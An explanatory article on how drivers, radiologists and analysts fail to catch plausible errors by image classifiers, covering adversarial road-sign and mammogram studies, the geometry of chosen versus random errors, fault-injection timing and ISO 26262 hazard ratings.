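Suppose a system makes 100 errors, 70 that look absurd and 30 that look plausible. An observer who catches 90 per cent of the absurd errors and 20 per cent of the plausible ones catches 69 in total and misses 31. If engineers then remove 60 of the absurd errors, the observer catches 15 of the remaining 40 and misses 25. The system is safer because fewer errors get through, but the observer now catches about 38 per cent of errors, down from 69 per cent. Anyone who assumes the old rate will expect the observer to miss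 about 12 errors instead of 25.

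## How drivers, radiologists and other supervisors detect these errors at work

Catching a wrong label at work takes more than recognising that it is wrong. To stop a car from running a misread stop sign, the driver has to complete five steps in order:

1. See the scene, including the sign.
2. Know what label the software has given the sign.
3. Notice that the label doesn't match the sign.
4. Work out what the car will do as a result.
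5. Act in time.

Let p₁ be the chance that the driver completes the first step, and let each later p be the chance of completing that step after completing all the earlier ones. The chance of preventing harm, which is close to what ISO 26262 calls controllability, is then

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

A driver who manages each of the five steps 90 per cent of the time succeeds in only 59 per cent of cases. Most experiments measure only one or two of the steps, so a good result in one experiment doesn't mean that the overall success rate is high.

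Some drivers may not be watching the road when these errors occur. Under the widely used driving automation scale from the engineering body SAE International, a Level 2 driver must watch the road the whole time, but a Level 3 driver may look away until the car asks them to take over. A plausible misclassification usually doesn't trigger that request, because the software gives the wrong label with the same confidence as a right one.

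Even an attentive driver can notice a plausible error too late to correct it. Suppose a car has misclassified a stop sign as "give way" and is approaching the line at 20 kilometres per hour (the figures are invented). To stop gently, it would have to start braking about 7.7 metres before the line. If the driver notices at that point that the car isn't braking and takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 8.3 metres and crosses the line before the driver touches the pedal. Up to the braking point, the car behaves just as it would for a stop sign. If the label had been "speed limit 45", the car wouldn't have slowed down at all, and the driver might have noticed the error much earlier.

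### What people expect the software to recognise

A driver who can't see the software's labels has to guess them. Garcia, Mishler and colleagues studied these guesses in *Drivers' Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems* (2022). They showed 205 university students an ordinary stop sign and one covered with a coloured pattern from a 2017 attack that had cut classification accuracy to zero. The students rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with two statements about each sign.

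| Sign | "This image shows a stop sign" | "Current AI will classify it as a stop sign" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.96 | 4.50 |
| Altered | 4.92 | 4.15 |

The students expected AI to find the altered sign harder, but only slightly.

*Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs* by Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2025), a follow-up with more kinds of sign and alteration, tested 166 people on 11 types of sign. Each sign appeared in its original form, with its pixels scrambled, and under two kinds of attack, faint noise and visible alterations. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated AI's ability to classify the signs at around 6 for both kinds of attack. Their ratings of AI and of themselves, combined, averaged 6.16 for the originals, 6.16 for faint noise, 6.15 for visible alterations and 2.54 for scrambled signs. Participants seem to have expected AI to misclassify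 only the signs that they would misclassify too.

Participants also gave higher ratings, both for themselves and for AI, to signs they considered more important for safety, perhaps because these signs are more familiar. But Garcia and colleagues point out that image classifiers don't process signs differently according to their importance. A driver who assumes otherwise might pay least attention at a stop sign, where an error matters most.

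Both papers conclude that people overestimate AI. This is true of the classifiers these attacks were designed to defeat, though less clearly true of cars on the road. UC Irvine (2025) announced that stickers can make signs undetectable to the software in some vehicles, but Wang, Xie and colleagues mostly failed when they tried to hide signs from production cars. A supervisor who expects a car to recognise a sign with stickers on it will usually be right, but this expectation won't help them predict when the car will fail.

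### Drivers who have just watched a failure

In *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023) also showed people what the car did next. They recruited 100 US car owners online and first showed them four pictures: a stop sign and a road surface, each with and without an alteration. The altered road had a patch that looked like dirt but caused lane-keeping software to lose the lane.

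Participants gave the altered pictures clearly lower ratings, so they had noticed the difference. They also rated AI below human drivers overall. With the dirty patch, however, they thought AI would find the lane lines about as well as they could themselves. Their average rating of AI on the altered pictures was above the midpoint of the scale, and they were more confident that it would drive safely over the patch than past the altered stop sign.

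Each participant then watched one of two simulated drives, each about 11 seconds long. In one, the car reaches the patch, swerves left and hits an oncoming lorry. Of the 43 people who saw this, 28 blamed a fault or confusion in the AI, and 24 mentioned the state of the road. Several thought the patch was ice. That is a sensible guess, since drivers meet ice far more often than attacks, but it attributes the crash to the weather instead of to how the software interpreted the road.

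In the other video, the car fails to recognise an altered stop sign and overshoots it without hitting anything. Zhang and colleagues had asked the 57 viewers to supervise the car, but when asked what had happened, 54 said that the car or the AI had stopped at the sign. Only three explicitly mentioned something wrong with the sign, and 25 seemed not to understand why a driver would need to take over. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people missed the violation because human drivers overshoot stop signs so often. The sign's size and angle in the video may also have made the alteration hard to see.

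On average, neither group believed that an attack had caused what they saw. A driver can still brake without knowing why the car went wrong, but a driver who blames ice won't report the adversarial patch afterwards, and the next car will drive over it.

Participants said they would have taken over, more strongly after the crash video than after the stop-sign video. These ratings don't measure takeover performance, because the participants weren't driving and already knew how the video ended. A driver would have had only a few seconds between the first effect of the patch and the collision.

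Zhang and colleagues also asked viewers what information would help. After the crash video, 34 of the 43 viewers wanted an alert. An alert works if the software detects that it has lost the lane, but it can't help when the software makes an error with high confidence. After the stop-sign video, 20 of the 57 viewers wanted an explicit message that the car had detected a stop sign. That would be more useful against a plausible misclassification, because a driver who sees the sign but gets no message, or a "give way" message, can notice the mismatch.

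### Tests in driving simulators

A simulator can measure whether people look at an altered sign and whether they take control. In *Avara* (2024), Ma, Zhang and colleagues report that conventional simulators can cost $250,000 to $500,000. They built a virtual-reality version with eye tracking for less than $2,000 and used it to test 60 people on seven stop signs altered by several kinds of attack.

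Drivers' eye movements showed much more awareness of the SLAP attack than of some others, including versions with shadows and faint noise. Common formulas for measuring how inconspicuous an attack is did not reflect what drivers noticed. This agrees with the earlier finding that such formulas predict human judgement less well when people have no original for comparison. Ma and colleagues also treat perceiving an altered sign and responding to it as separate abilities. A driver might stare at an odd sign out of curiosity without expecting the car to misread it.

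Displays can help with the second step, knowing how the software has labelled the scene. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this with 48 drivers during "silent failures", in which the software misses a hazard and doesn't ask the driver to take over. The study involved no attacker, but an attack that hides a pedestrian from the software would look the same to the driver.

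The researchers tested four versions of a display projected onto the driver's view of the road: coloured, labelled boxes around the objects the software had detected, the car's planned path, both, or neither. When the software failed, the hazard had no box around it, or the planned path ran straight into it. The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, while the planned path increased their trust the most.

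More trust is not clearly a benefit in an experiment about failures. A green line that curves smoothly through a junction looks reassuring even if the software has misread the sign. Drivers can easily notice when a pedestrian in plain view has no box, but a box with the wrong label still looks complete, so they have to read the label to catch the error. Wang and colleagues left confidence scores out of the display to avoid overloading drivers. This probably matters little for plausible errors, since the wrong label may have a high score.

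In *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues report preliminary results from a Level 3 simulator in which the benefit of explanations seemed to depend on the type of attack.

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) simulated attacks on OpenPilot, which controls a car's speed and steering. Steering attacks were hard to counter, but highly alert drivers were notably better at preventing accidents. The paper also suggests that human intervention and basic safety mechanisms may prevent more accidents than some automated defences based on machine learning. However, Level 3 automation lets drivers do other things, and DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024), which summarises a study by the German inspection company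 and Dresden University of Technology, reports that a secondary task makes system errors harder to detect.

### Radiologists and altered mammograms

Radiologists have more time than drivers and years of training in reading medical images. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested radiologists on a demanding attack. The researchers trained image generators to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and to remove it from mammograms that showed cancer.

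They first gave the altered images to a diagnostic model. The table covers only images that the model had classified correctly before the alteration.

| Alteration | Correct before | Wrong after | Share fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer removed | 44 | 42 | 95.5% |
| Cancer inserted | 319 | 209 | 65.5% |
| Both | 363 | 251 | 69.1% |

Removing cancer from an image is more dangerous than inserting it, but the overall figure obscures the result for removal because most of the images were normal ones with cancer inserted. A false cancer would probably lead to further tests that could expose the error, while a patient whose cancer has been removed from the image may be sent home. The high success rate for removal may partly reflect the model's existing tendency to classify images as normal, since it had missed 30 of the 74 real cancer images before anyone altered them.

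Zhou and colleagues then asked five breast-imaging radiologists to judge whether images were real, not real or uncertain. The study had five sessions:

1. The radiologists looked at 100 real images, knowing that they were real.
2. They judged another 100 real images without knowing whether any were fake.
3. They judged 436 images, about half of them altered.
4. They studied 100 training examples, each with a real image, its altered version and a picture of the difference between them.
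5. They judged 440 new images, again about half altered.

The next table compares the sessions before and after training. "Real" is the share of unaltered images that each radiologist recognised as real, and "altered" is the share of altered images that she identified.

| Years of experience | Real, before | Altered, before | Real, after | Altered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 94% | 29% | 85% | 30% |
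| 13 | 65% | 51% | 49% | 65% |
| 12 | 100% | 35% | 97% | 51% |
| 7 | 94% | 71% | 95% | 70% |
| Under 1 | 61% | 44% | 65% | 27% |

Training clearly helped only the radiologist with 12 years of experience, who caught far more altered images and still recognised nearly all the real ones. The radiologist with 13 years also caught more, but she rejected so many real images that her overall accuracy fell from 58 to 57 per cent. She had become more suspicious of images in general, but no better at telling altered ones from real ones. The least experienced radiologist got worse at spotting alterations, and her overall accuracy fell from 53 to 46 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

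The paper suggests that less experienced radiologists may benefit less from this kind of training, but five people are too few to show that. The best performer had only seven years of experience. She was also the fastest before training, at about 7 seconds per image. The least experienced took about 19 seconds, but the extra time did not make up for not knowing what to look for.

Radiologists at work would have some advantages over those in the study and some disadvantages. The researchers had shrunk the images to about half their original width or less, and the radiologists could not consult a patient's earlier scans. Mammograms normally include two views of each breast, so a tumour inserted into one might be missing from the other. But unlike radiologists on an ordinary day, those in the study knew they were looking for fakes. They also gave no diagnoses, so their detection rates of 29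 to 71 per cent before training don't show how often they would have rejected the model's wrong answer.

### Intact evidence and altered evidence

Zhou and colleagues argue that whether an expert can catch the error depends on how the image was altered. Faint noise may change the model's diagnosis but leaves the anatomy unchanged, so a radiologist who sees healthy tissue labelled "cancer" can reject the label without noticing the noise. If an attacker has added a convincing tumour, the label matches the image, and the radiologist may make the same mistake as the model. They tested only altered anatomy and inferred the difference from the nature of the attacks.

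In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (2022), Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues blurred mammograms by different amounts and compared ten radiologists with neural networks. Blurring affected both for microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium, but only the networks for soft-tissue lesions such as masses. For soft-tissue lesions, much of the fine detail that only the networks used lay outside the areas that radiologists found most suspicious. Adversarial noise in that detail could therefore change a network's answer and leave the radiologist's own reading of these lesions sound. This evidence is indirect, because the study tested blurring rather than an attack.

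If networks use detail that radiologists ignore, a radiologist who sees nothing wrong in an image the software flags can't rule out that it has found something real. Hospitals buy such software partly because it might find what people miss. If the software is wrong, the radiologist can catch the error only by trusting her own reading over the software's.

Disagreement between radiologist and model is also too common to indicate an attack. The model tested by Zhou and colleagues misclassified 75 of 438 unaltered images, or 17 per cent, so a radiologist who was always right would have overruled it on about one in six. An error caused by an attack would look like the others. Overruling it could protect the patient, but nobody would learn that someone had tampered with the image.

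### Reliance on software that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. People reasonably learn it from experience, because checking software that is nearly always right rarely reveals an error. In the stop-sign study by Garcia and colleagues, students who trusted automated driving more also rated AI higher on the altered sign, though the correlation was modest (0.27).

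Reliance also shows in how people drive. Wang and colleagues cite a simulator experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues in which people braked later after a silent failure than when driving the car themselves. In another, by Louw and colleagues, drivers busy with a different task responded more slowly when lane-keeping failed silently. Both delays use up time needed for the fifth step, even if the driver recognises the hazard as soon as they look up.

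Most experiments probably overstate how vigilant supervisors are, because errors have to be frequent for researchers to count them. In *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, Chen and Liu (2025) compared systems that were 93, 80 and 60 per cent reliable. Even the 93 per cent system would give a driver regular practice at dealing with mistakes. In the mammogram test sessions, about half the images were fakes. A working radiologist might never see a fake, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

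Rarity also made real images harder to recognise in the mammogram study. In the second session, which contained no fakes, three of the five radiologists failed to recognise at least 40 per cent of the real images as real. All five did better on real images in the next session, where half the images were altered. Zhou and colleagues think seeing fakes helped the radiologists learn what real images looked like. Radiologists would get no such help in a clinic where fakes are extremely rare. They would either stay suspicious and waste time on real images or stop being suspicious and miss the fakes.

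Planting known errors in the workload could keep supervisors in practice and measure how often they catch them. The planted errors would have to be plausible, because a radiologist who reliably catches a mammogram labelled as a knee might still overlook a tumour that the system missed.

### Supervisors who see only the output

In an IEEE Spectrum essay on military AI, the philosopher David Danks argues that human performance is "strongly robust" to adversarial attacks on AI. People can see that a turtle is not a rifle, and they still obey a stop sign with tape on it. He therefore recommends keeping people involved in decisions so that they can recognise an attack and correct the system.

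The students rated their own ability to recognise an altered stop sign as near-perfect, which supports his argument. But reading the sign is only the first of the five steps. The viewers of the stop-sign video could also read the sign, and nearly all of them said that the car had stopped. The altered mammograms are a harder case for his argument because even the first step can fail when the image a person sees clearly is itself false.

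Danks makes an exception for intelligence and surveillance, where software sorts through more data than people could ever look at. An analyst may get a map of labelled objects without the images behind them. Danks worries that such attacks can produce bizarre errors that no ordinary deception would cause. But even without the image, an analyst would have a fair chance of querying a bizarre label. If a lorry at a military base were labelled as a missile launcher, the analyst would have much less reason to question the label, and the error could do more harm.

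Requiring the software to supply evidence for each label would restore the first step, but Danks sees several obstacles. The requirement would restrict the choice of models and might limit their performance. Some systems process data on the sensor itself and may not keep the original image. In a crisis, people may not have time to look at the evidence.

Checking a random sample takes less work than checking everything, but it works poorly against a few well-chosen errors. If an analyst inspects the original image for one label in 20, any particular altered image has a 5 per cent chance of being inspected. With ten altered images, the chance of inspecting at least one rises to about 40 per cent, and the analyst still has to recognise the error. A better plan is to inspect the images behind the labels that would change a decision, however ordinary those labels look. Similarly, if a clinic lets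 software clear normal mammograms without a radiologist, the images most worth sampling are those marked "normal", since nobody else will look at them.

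## How chosen errors differ from random ones

An analyst who checks one label in 20 will get a fair estimate of how often the software goes wrong by chance, but will probably miss most of ten planted errors. An attacker chooses the disturbance, where and when to use it, and often the wrong label it produces, so the rate of random failures is a poor guide to the effect of an attack. Natural errors share features with both random failures and attacks.

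### How much noise it takes to cross a boundary

Suppose an image lies at distance r from the nearest decision boundary, and the boundary is flat. An attacker who knows the direction to the boundary can reach it with a change of size r. Random noise has no preferred direction, so nearly all of it moves the image parallel to the boundary.

Let d be the number of values in the image and ρ the norm of the noise. Write the noise as ρu, where u is a random direction of length 1, and let ν be the direction of length 1 that points straight at the boundary. The noise moves the image towards the boundary by ρ(u·ν). The squares of u's d components add up to 1, and no direction is more likely than any other, so each square averages 1/d. The same is true of the component along ν:

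average of (u·ν)² = 1/d

A typical movement towards or away from the boundary is therefore ρ/√d. For this to equal r, the noise needs a norm of about

ρ ≈ r√d

A 224 by 224 colour image has three values per pixel, so the number of dimensions, d, is 150,528 and √d is about 388. Random noise typically has to be about 388 times as large as the chosen change to move the image as far towards the boundary. Noise that large still crosses the boundary only about 16 per cent of the time, because half the time it moves the image away, and the movement roughly follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is r, the distance to the boundary. If the noise is only ten times as large as the chosen change, the boundary is nearly 39 standard deviations away.

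The changes that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found for GoogLeNet averaged about 0.2 per cent of the size of the image. Random noise with a similar effect would be about 388 times as large, or about 78 per cent of the size of the image.

### Networks that withstand noise but not attacks

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, compared chosen and random changes to images on real networks. They first looked for the smallest successful attack on each image. They then tried 2,000 random changes of up to two, five or ten times that size, and counted the image as a failure if any of them altered its label.

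The table gives results for test images. The noise columns include only images on which an attack had succeeded. The last column is calculated from the paper's bound for a flat boundary, under which one random change succeeds with probability at most ½(1 − r²/ρ²)^(d/2).

| Images | d | Attack succeeded | Noise up to 5 times the size | Noise up to 10 times the size | Flat-boundary limit at 10 times |
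|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 784 | 53% | 13% | 57% | 100% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77% | 5.1% | 36% | 0.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90% | 2.6% | 41% | 0.02% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94% | Not reported | 2.5% | Practically 0% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97% | Not reported | 1.4% | Practically 0% |

The networks tested on the first three collections were small and each separated two classes, while the ImageNet networks chose among 1,000. On traffic signs, noise of up to twice the attack's size changed the label of only 0.36 per cent of images, even with 2,000 attempts on each. A tester who used only noise of that size would conclude that the networks were very stable.

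Sutton and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Two classes each fill a ball of radius 1, with the centres 0.1 apart and a flat boundary halfway between them. In three dimensions, the balls overlap almost completely and the classifier does little better than guessing. But in many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre, so almost every point is about 0.05 from the boundary, on the correct side.

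With 10,000 dimensions and evenly filled balls, their theorems imply that the classifier mislabels fewer than two points in a million. Yet a chosen change of size 0.1 can make it mislabel practically any point. A random change ten times as large causes a wrong label at most 4.4 per cent of the time, and with 150,528 dimensions, less than once in 10²⁰ attempts. The same geometry can therefore produce high accuracy, resistance to random noise and vulnerability to attack.

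In experiments on CIFAR-10, adding even large random changes to the training images left the networks about as vulnerable to attack and made them much less accurate.

### Where the flat boundary misleads

The flat-boundary model explains why noise is so inefficient, but its numbers can be badly wrong. On CIFAR-10, it predicts that noise ten times the attack's size will succeed on 0.02 per cent of images, but the measured figure was 41 per cent. On the clothing pictures, it predicts that noise at ten times the attack's size will succeed on nearly every image, but the measured figure was only 57 per cent.

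Part of the gap may come from how the researchers measured r. In a 2023 preprint of the paper, Sutton and colleagues explain that they tested 100 sizes of change in a single direction, so the smallest successful attack gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. If the boundary were about five eighths as far away, a flat boundary would account for the 41 per cent. But there would still be almost no failures at five times the attack's size, where they measured 2.6 per cent. Real boundaries also bend, and large noise may cross a boundary other than the nearest one.

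The model also assumes a gap between the image and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues analysed two classes with no gap between them, and found that the chance of noise altering a label stayed roughly constant as they added dimensions. A half-hidden sign that the software can barely tell from another sign might behave like this, with ordinary camera noise changing its label. A clear gap protects against such errors, but it also prevents tests with random noise from revealing the weakness to attack.

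Fog lightens large areas of a picture together and a shadow darkens them, so neither spreads its effect evenly over 150,528 independent directions as random noise does. Such changes can move an image much further towards a boundary than noise of the same norm. Sutton and colleagues conclude that natural changes in the surroundings affect image classifiers very differently from random noise. The factor of 388 therefore compares attacks with noise, and the factor for natural errors may be much smaller.

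### Choosing the moment

A wrong output does most harm when a self-driving car has no time to recover from it. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) studied this in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* by corrupting values inside driving software and observing the simulated car. They recorded a hazard if the car came within 1 metre of the nearest object in its path or left its lane.

Their tool, DriveFI, can inject faults at random or search for the ones most likely to cause harm. In 5,000 random tests over several weeks, on driving systems from NVIDIA and Baidu, they found no hazards. For the guided search, DriveFI calculates a safety margin for each camera frame:

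margin = distance the car can travel without a collision − distance it needs to stop

DriveFI looks for frames in which the safety margin is positive but a particular fault would reduce it to zero or less. In one example, another driver changes lanes in front of the car on a motorway, and the margin falls from 20 metres to 2. DriveFI then raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car can no longer stop in time. With a margin of 20 metres, the same fault would probably have been harmless.

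| | Random selection | Guided selection |
|---|---|---|
| Time to choose or test faults | Several weeks | Under 4 hours to choose, about 54 to simulate |
| Faults judged safety-critical | 0 | 561 |
| Hazards confirmed in simulation | 0 | 460 |

The 460 hazards came from only 68 of 7,200 frames. In one of the three drives, no vehicle was directly ahead of the car or behind it, and DriveFI found no critical frames. In another, the critical moments came when the software first registered a pedestrian and when the car began to brake. At the first moment, DriveFI made the software lose or relabel the pedestrian.

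Timing clearly matters, but the contrast between the 460 hazards found by the guided search and the zero found by random testing exaggerates how much, because the two methods drew from different sets of faults. Many random tests flipped single bits in a graphics processor, while the guided search chose from 41 more drastic faults, such as a vanished obstacle or full throttle, and only in Baidu's software. Those 41 faults could occur in any of 7,200 frames, which gives 295,200 combinations, and 460 is 0.16 per cent of them. At that rate, 5,000 random tests drawn from the same list should have found about eight hazards.

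Random faults usually fade because new sensor data soon replaces the corrupted value, other sensors contradict it, or the car brakes to make up for extra speed. Longer faults are harder to correct. When Jha and colleagues corrupted the same value for 10 to 100 consecutive frames, a few tests ended in hazards even without the guided search. In one, the throttle stuck at its maximum for 30 frames, and the fault began too late for the brakes to compensate.

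These experiments corrupted values directly, which is easier than altering what a camera sees. But attacks on perception also seem to depend on timing. *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2020) reports that its well-timed attacks forced emergency braking 33 times as often as random ones and caused accidents in 52.6 per cent of simulated drives. An attacker using a sticker can't time the error to a particular camera frame, but can place the sticker at a junction where failing to stop is dangerous.

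### One sign and many cars

Suppose that cars misread stop signs at random, once in 1,000 passes. The errors will be scattered over different signs and days. Now suppose instead that somebody alters one of 1,000 signs in a way that always fools a particular model. If all the signs get equal traffic, the model's average error rate is the same, but all its errors happen at one junction. Every car running the model misreads that sign on every pass until somebody repairs it.

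Backups help less when errors are dependent. If two cameras each misread a sign once in 1,000 frames and their errors are independent, both will be wrong at the same time in about one frame in a million. If the same sticker fools both, they fail together about as often as either fails alone.

Sutton and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect shared errors. In their two-ball model, if there are enough dimensions, a change that pushes one point well past the boundary will almost certainly do the same to any other point of its class. Ozbulak and colleagues' photographs that fooled a second network also support this expectation. Neither result measures how consistently one altered object would fool a fleet of cars, which would approach it at different angles and in different light. Correlation between the cars' errors can also help the defender, because an alteration that fails against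 a model will probably fail against most cars that run it.

Repeated tests of one altered sign therefore carry less information than they seem to. If researchers test n passes in total, with m passes for each sign, and c is the correlation between the results for the same sign, the number of independent passes that would be equally informative is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)c)

If a car passes each of 50 altered signs 20 times, and results for the same sign have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 passes give only about as much information as 95 independent ones. If the car misreads the sign in 10 per cent of passes, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, instead of the 2 expected from 1,000 independent passes.

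Natural errors can also be correlated. Jha's *Design and Assessment of Safe Autonomous Vehicles* reports that detectors often miss the same object many frames in a row. The 99th percentile for the length of these runs was 31 frames for pedestrians and 59.4 for vehicles. If misses were independent from frame to frame, a detector would have to miss a pedestrian in about 86 per cent of frames to produce runs that long. A worn sign could likewise mislead every car that passes. It differs from an altered sign because nobody chose which sign wore out or what the software would mistake it for.

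### What observers get to see

Random noise strong enough to mislead a network is usually obvious to a person. Sutton and colleagues show a picture of an aeroplane under so much random noise that a person can hardly make it out, although the network still classifies it correctly. Beside it is an attacked picture of a cat that a person still recognises but the network misclassifies. Someone checking the two pictures for likely errors would suspect the aeroplane.

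Hardware faults are often easy to detect too. In Jha and colleagues' tests on graphics processors, 7.35 per cent of faults crashed or froze the driving software, while 1.9 per cent silently corrupted its commands to the car. A car can detect a software crash and switch to a backup, but a wrong label assigned with high confidence looks like normal operation.

An attacker can also make errors harder to notice by choosing a wrong label that fits the scene. Suppose that ten wrong labels are possible at a junction and two of them fit. An observer misses 80 per cent of errors that fit and 10 per cent of the others. If the wrong label is equally likely to be any of the ten, the observer misses 24 per cent of errors, whether or not an attacker caused them. If an attacker always picks a fitting label, the observer misses 80 per cent. These figures are invented, and real natural errors don't fall evenly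 across labels, since Stock and Cisse's participants accepted many of them.

### Signs that fall over

Gilmer and colleagues doubted that small perturbations of road signs deserved so much attention. Stop signs blow over in the wind, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and detectors sometimes misread ordinary signs, so designers already have to build cars that stay safe when stop-sign detection fails. An attacker could also more simply knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Gilmer and colleagues added that a classifier isn't obviously better if it resists tiny perturbations but reads unaltered signs less accurately.

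Several of these differences don't resolve this objection. A sign lying in the grass is missing for every car until someone puts it back, and an attacker who removes a sign can choose the junction just as freely. The small size of a perturbation matters only if somebody would notice a larger one. People are likely to report and replace a fallen sign, while a subtly altered one may stay in place for months. A driver who sees the altered sign can still obey it, but has to notice in time that the car won't.

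Safeguards that work well on average against random errors may be far too weak against errors an attacker chooses. Suppose a car misreads one stop sign in 1,000, and its safeguards, including the driver, fail to correct one misreading in 100. The car then runs one stop sign in 100,000. If an attacker alters a sign so that the car misreads it every time, the car runs that sign once in 100 passes. If the false label is so plausible that the safeguards miss half of these errors, the car runs the sign half the time.

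Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that learned systems can fail in ways that ordinary test errors don't reveal. Their objection still holds as advice about what to prioritize for road signs. A map that records where stop signs should be, or extra caution wherever traffic crosses, would protect against fallen, covered and misread signs, whereas robustness to tiny perturbations protects against only some of the misreadings. But Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, point out that stop signs can appear unexpectedly near roadworks and school buses, and that stored maps may not update at once.

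The objection is weaker for a hospital archive or a video feed. Deleting a scan would alert the staff, so an attacker who wants a wrong diagnosis needs an image that still looks ordinary.

### Average and worst-case test results

The usual test of a classifier f gives the average error on unaltered images:

average error = share of images x with f(x) ≠ y

A robustness test asks instead whether any allowed change causes an error:

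error under attack = share of images x with f(x + δ) ≠ y for some ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Chosen errors can differ greatly from random ones. A one-step change in pixel value raised the error rate of Redgrave and Czajka's ordinary network from about 26 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

The second measure uses the worst change to each image, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that it still averages over images. A low score doesn't guarantee that the model will classify a particular stop sign correctly, and an attacker can look for the signs on which the model does worst. The score is also only a lower limit on the error under attack, because the tester's search may miss errors. Gilmer and colleagues cite work showing that 18 proposed defences were less robust than their designers had reported.

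Mathematical proofs that no allowed change can alter an image's label set an upper limit on the error rate under attack. If an attack succeeds on 30 per cent of images and proofs rule out errors on 50 per cent, the true rate lies between 30 and 50 per cent. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* looks for guarantees of this kind.

Random noise can also help to establish such a limit if it is strong enough. Suppose a tester adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to every value in an image, and the label stays the same in a share p of the noisy copies. For a flat boundary,

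r = σ × z(p)

where z is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ. If 99 per cent of the copies keep their label, the boundary is about 2.33σ away. The noise itself has a norm of about σ√d, so it is far larger than the change whose effect it measures, as the earlier derivation requires.

Sutton and colleagues argue that methods based on noise need impractically many samples in high dimensions. That is true when the noise is only a few times larger than the attack, because such noise almost never changes a label. Stronger noise needs fewer samples, but the network must then classify very noisy pictures, and networks trained to do that lose accuracy on clean ones.

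Neither kind of error rate shows whether the software gets the answer right in time. Vassilev and colleagues, who did this work at NIST, address timing by linking detection to stopping distance. For a car at s kilometres per hour, with a reaction time of t seconds and road friction f, they calculate the stopping distance in metres as

stopping distance = s × t / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

A car travelling at 30 miles per hour, with a one-second reaction time, needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 on wet. Five object detectors run on the same pictures, and their confidence that a stop sign is present is averaged. The average has to reach a set threshold while the car is still farther from the sign than its stopping distance.

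Most of the tests used simulated driving, with some recordings from a real vehicle as a check. Fog and low sun reduced performance most, and partly hidden signs reduced it further in bad weather. Performance also fell with distance, which is a problem on a wet road because the car has to recognise the sign from twice as far away. An average error rate over all frames would hide this, because the many correct frames close to the sign would offset the errors farther out.

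They also report how much the five detectors disagree. If four gave a confidence of 0.9 and one gave 0, the average would still be 0.72, but the standard deviation would be 0.36. This disagreement matters because a car may rely on only one of the detectors, and an attacker would look for a change that fools that one.

The tests cover vandalised signs as well as weather, but the researchers chose the conditions in advance, so the results don't give a worst-case bound. To test more closely what an attacker could do, researchers would need to search for alterations that make the car misread the sign until it is too close to stop, much as DriveFI searched for the frames in which a fault would do the most harm.

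## How safety assessment treats errors that observers miss

Before engineers build a driving function, they rate the danger of each way it could go wrong, and the rating determines how much protection they add. They rate malfunctions using hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), from ISO 26262, and attacks using threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), from the security standard ISO/SAE 21434. Both procedures can give a problem a lower rating because somebody is likely to notice it, so both can underrate a plausible misclassification.

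### HARA and the driver's reaction

In a HARA, engineers list the situations a car gets into, such as driving at medium speed on a road with pedestrians. They then suppose that a particular malfunction occurs in each situation and rate three things:

- Severity is how badly the resulting crash could hurt people, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure is how often the car is in that situation, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). It doesn't measure how often the malfunction happens.
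- Controllability is how well the driver and other people nearby can avoid the harm by reacting in time, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable).

The three ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D and sets how rigorous the development has to be. Below A is QM, for "quality management", where a company's ordinary quality procedures are enough. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* by Becker and colleagues (2018), a study for the US road-safety agency NHTSA, reproduces the full table from ISO 26262. These are its rows for the highest severity:

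| Severity and exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3, E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3, E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3, E3 | A | B | C |
| S3, E4 | B | C | D |

The sum of the three class numbers determines the level throughout the table. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. One step in controllability therefore counts as much as one step in severity.

At a junction where failing to stop could kill someone, the hazard might be rated S3 and E4. If the system misreads the stop sign as "speed limit 45", an attentive driver will probably correct the error, so an engineer might rate it C2, "normally controllable", which gives ASIL C. If the system misreads the sign as "give way", the driver may notice too late to stop before the line, so the error is closer to C3, which gives ASIL D.

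The ratings in this example are illustrative, but they show why a HARA should have more than one entry for "misread stop sign". ISO 26262 requires engineers to give each hazard the highest level that any situation produces, so listing the plausible error separately would raise the level for the whole hazard. The higher level would require stricter development and testing, although that alone wouldn't make a neural network read the sign correctly.

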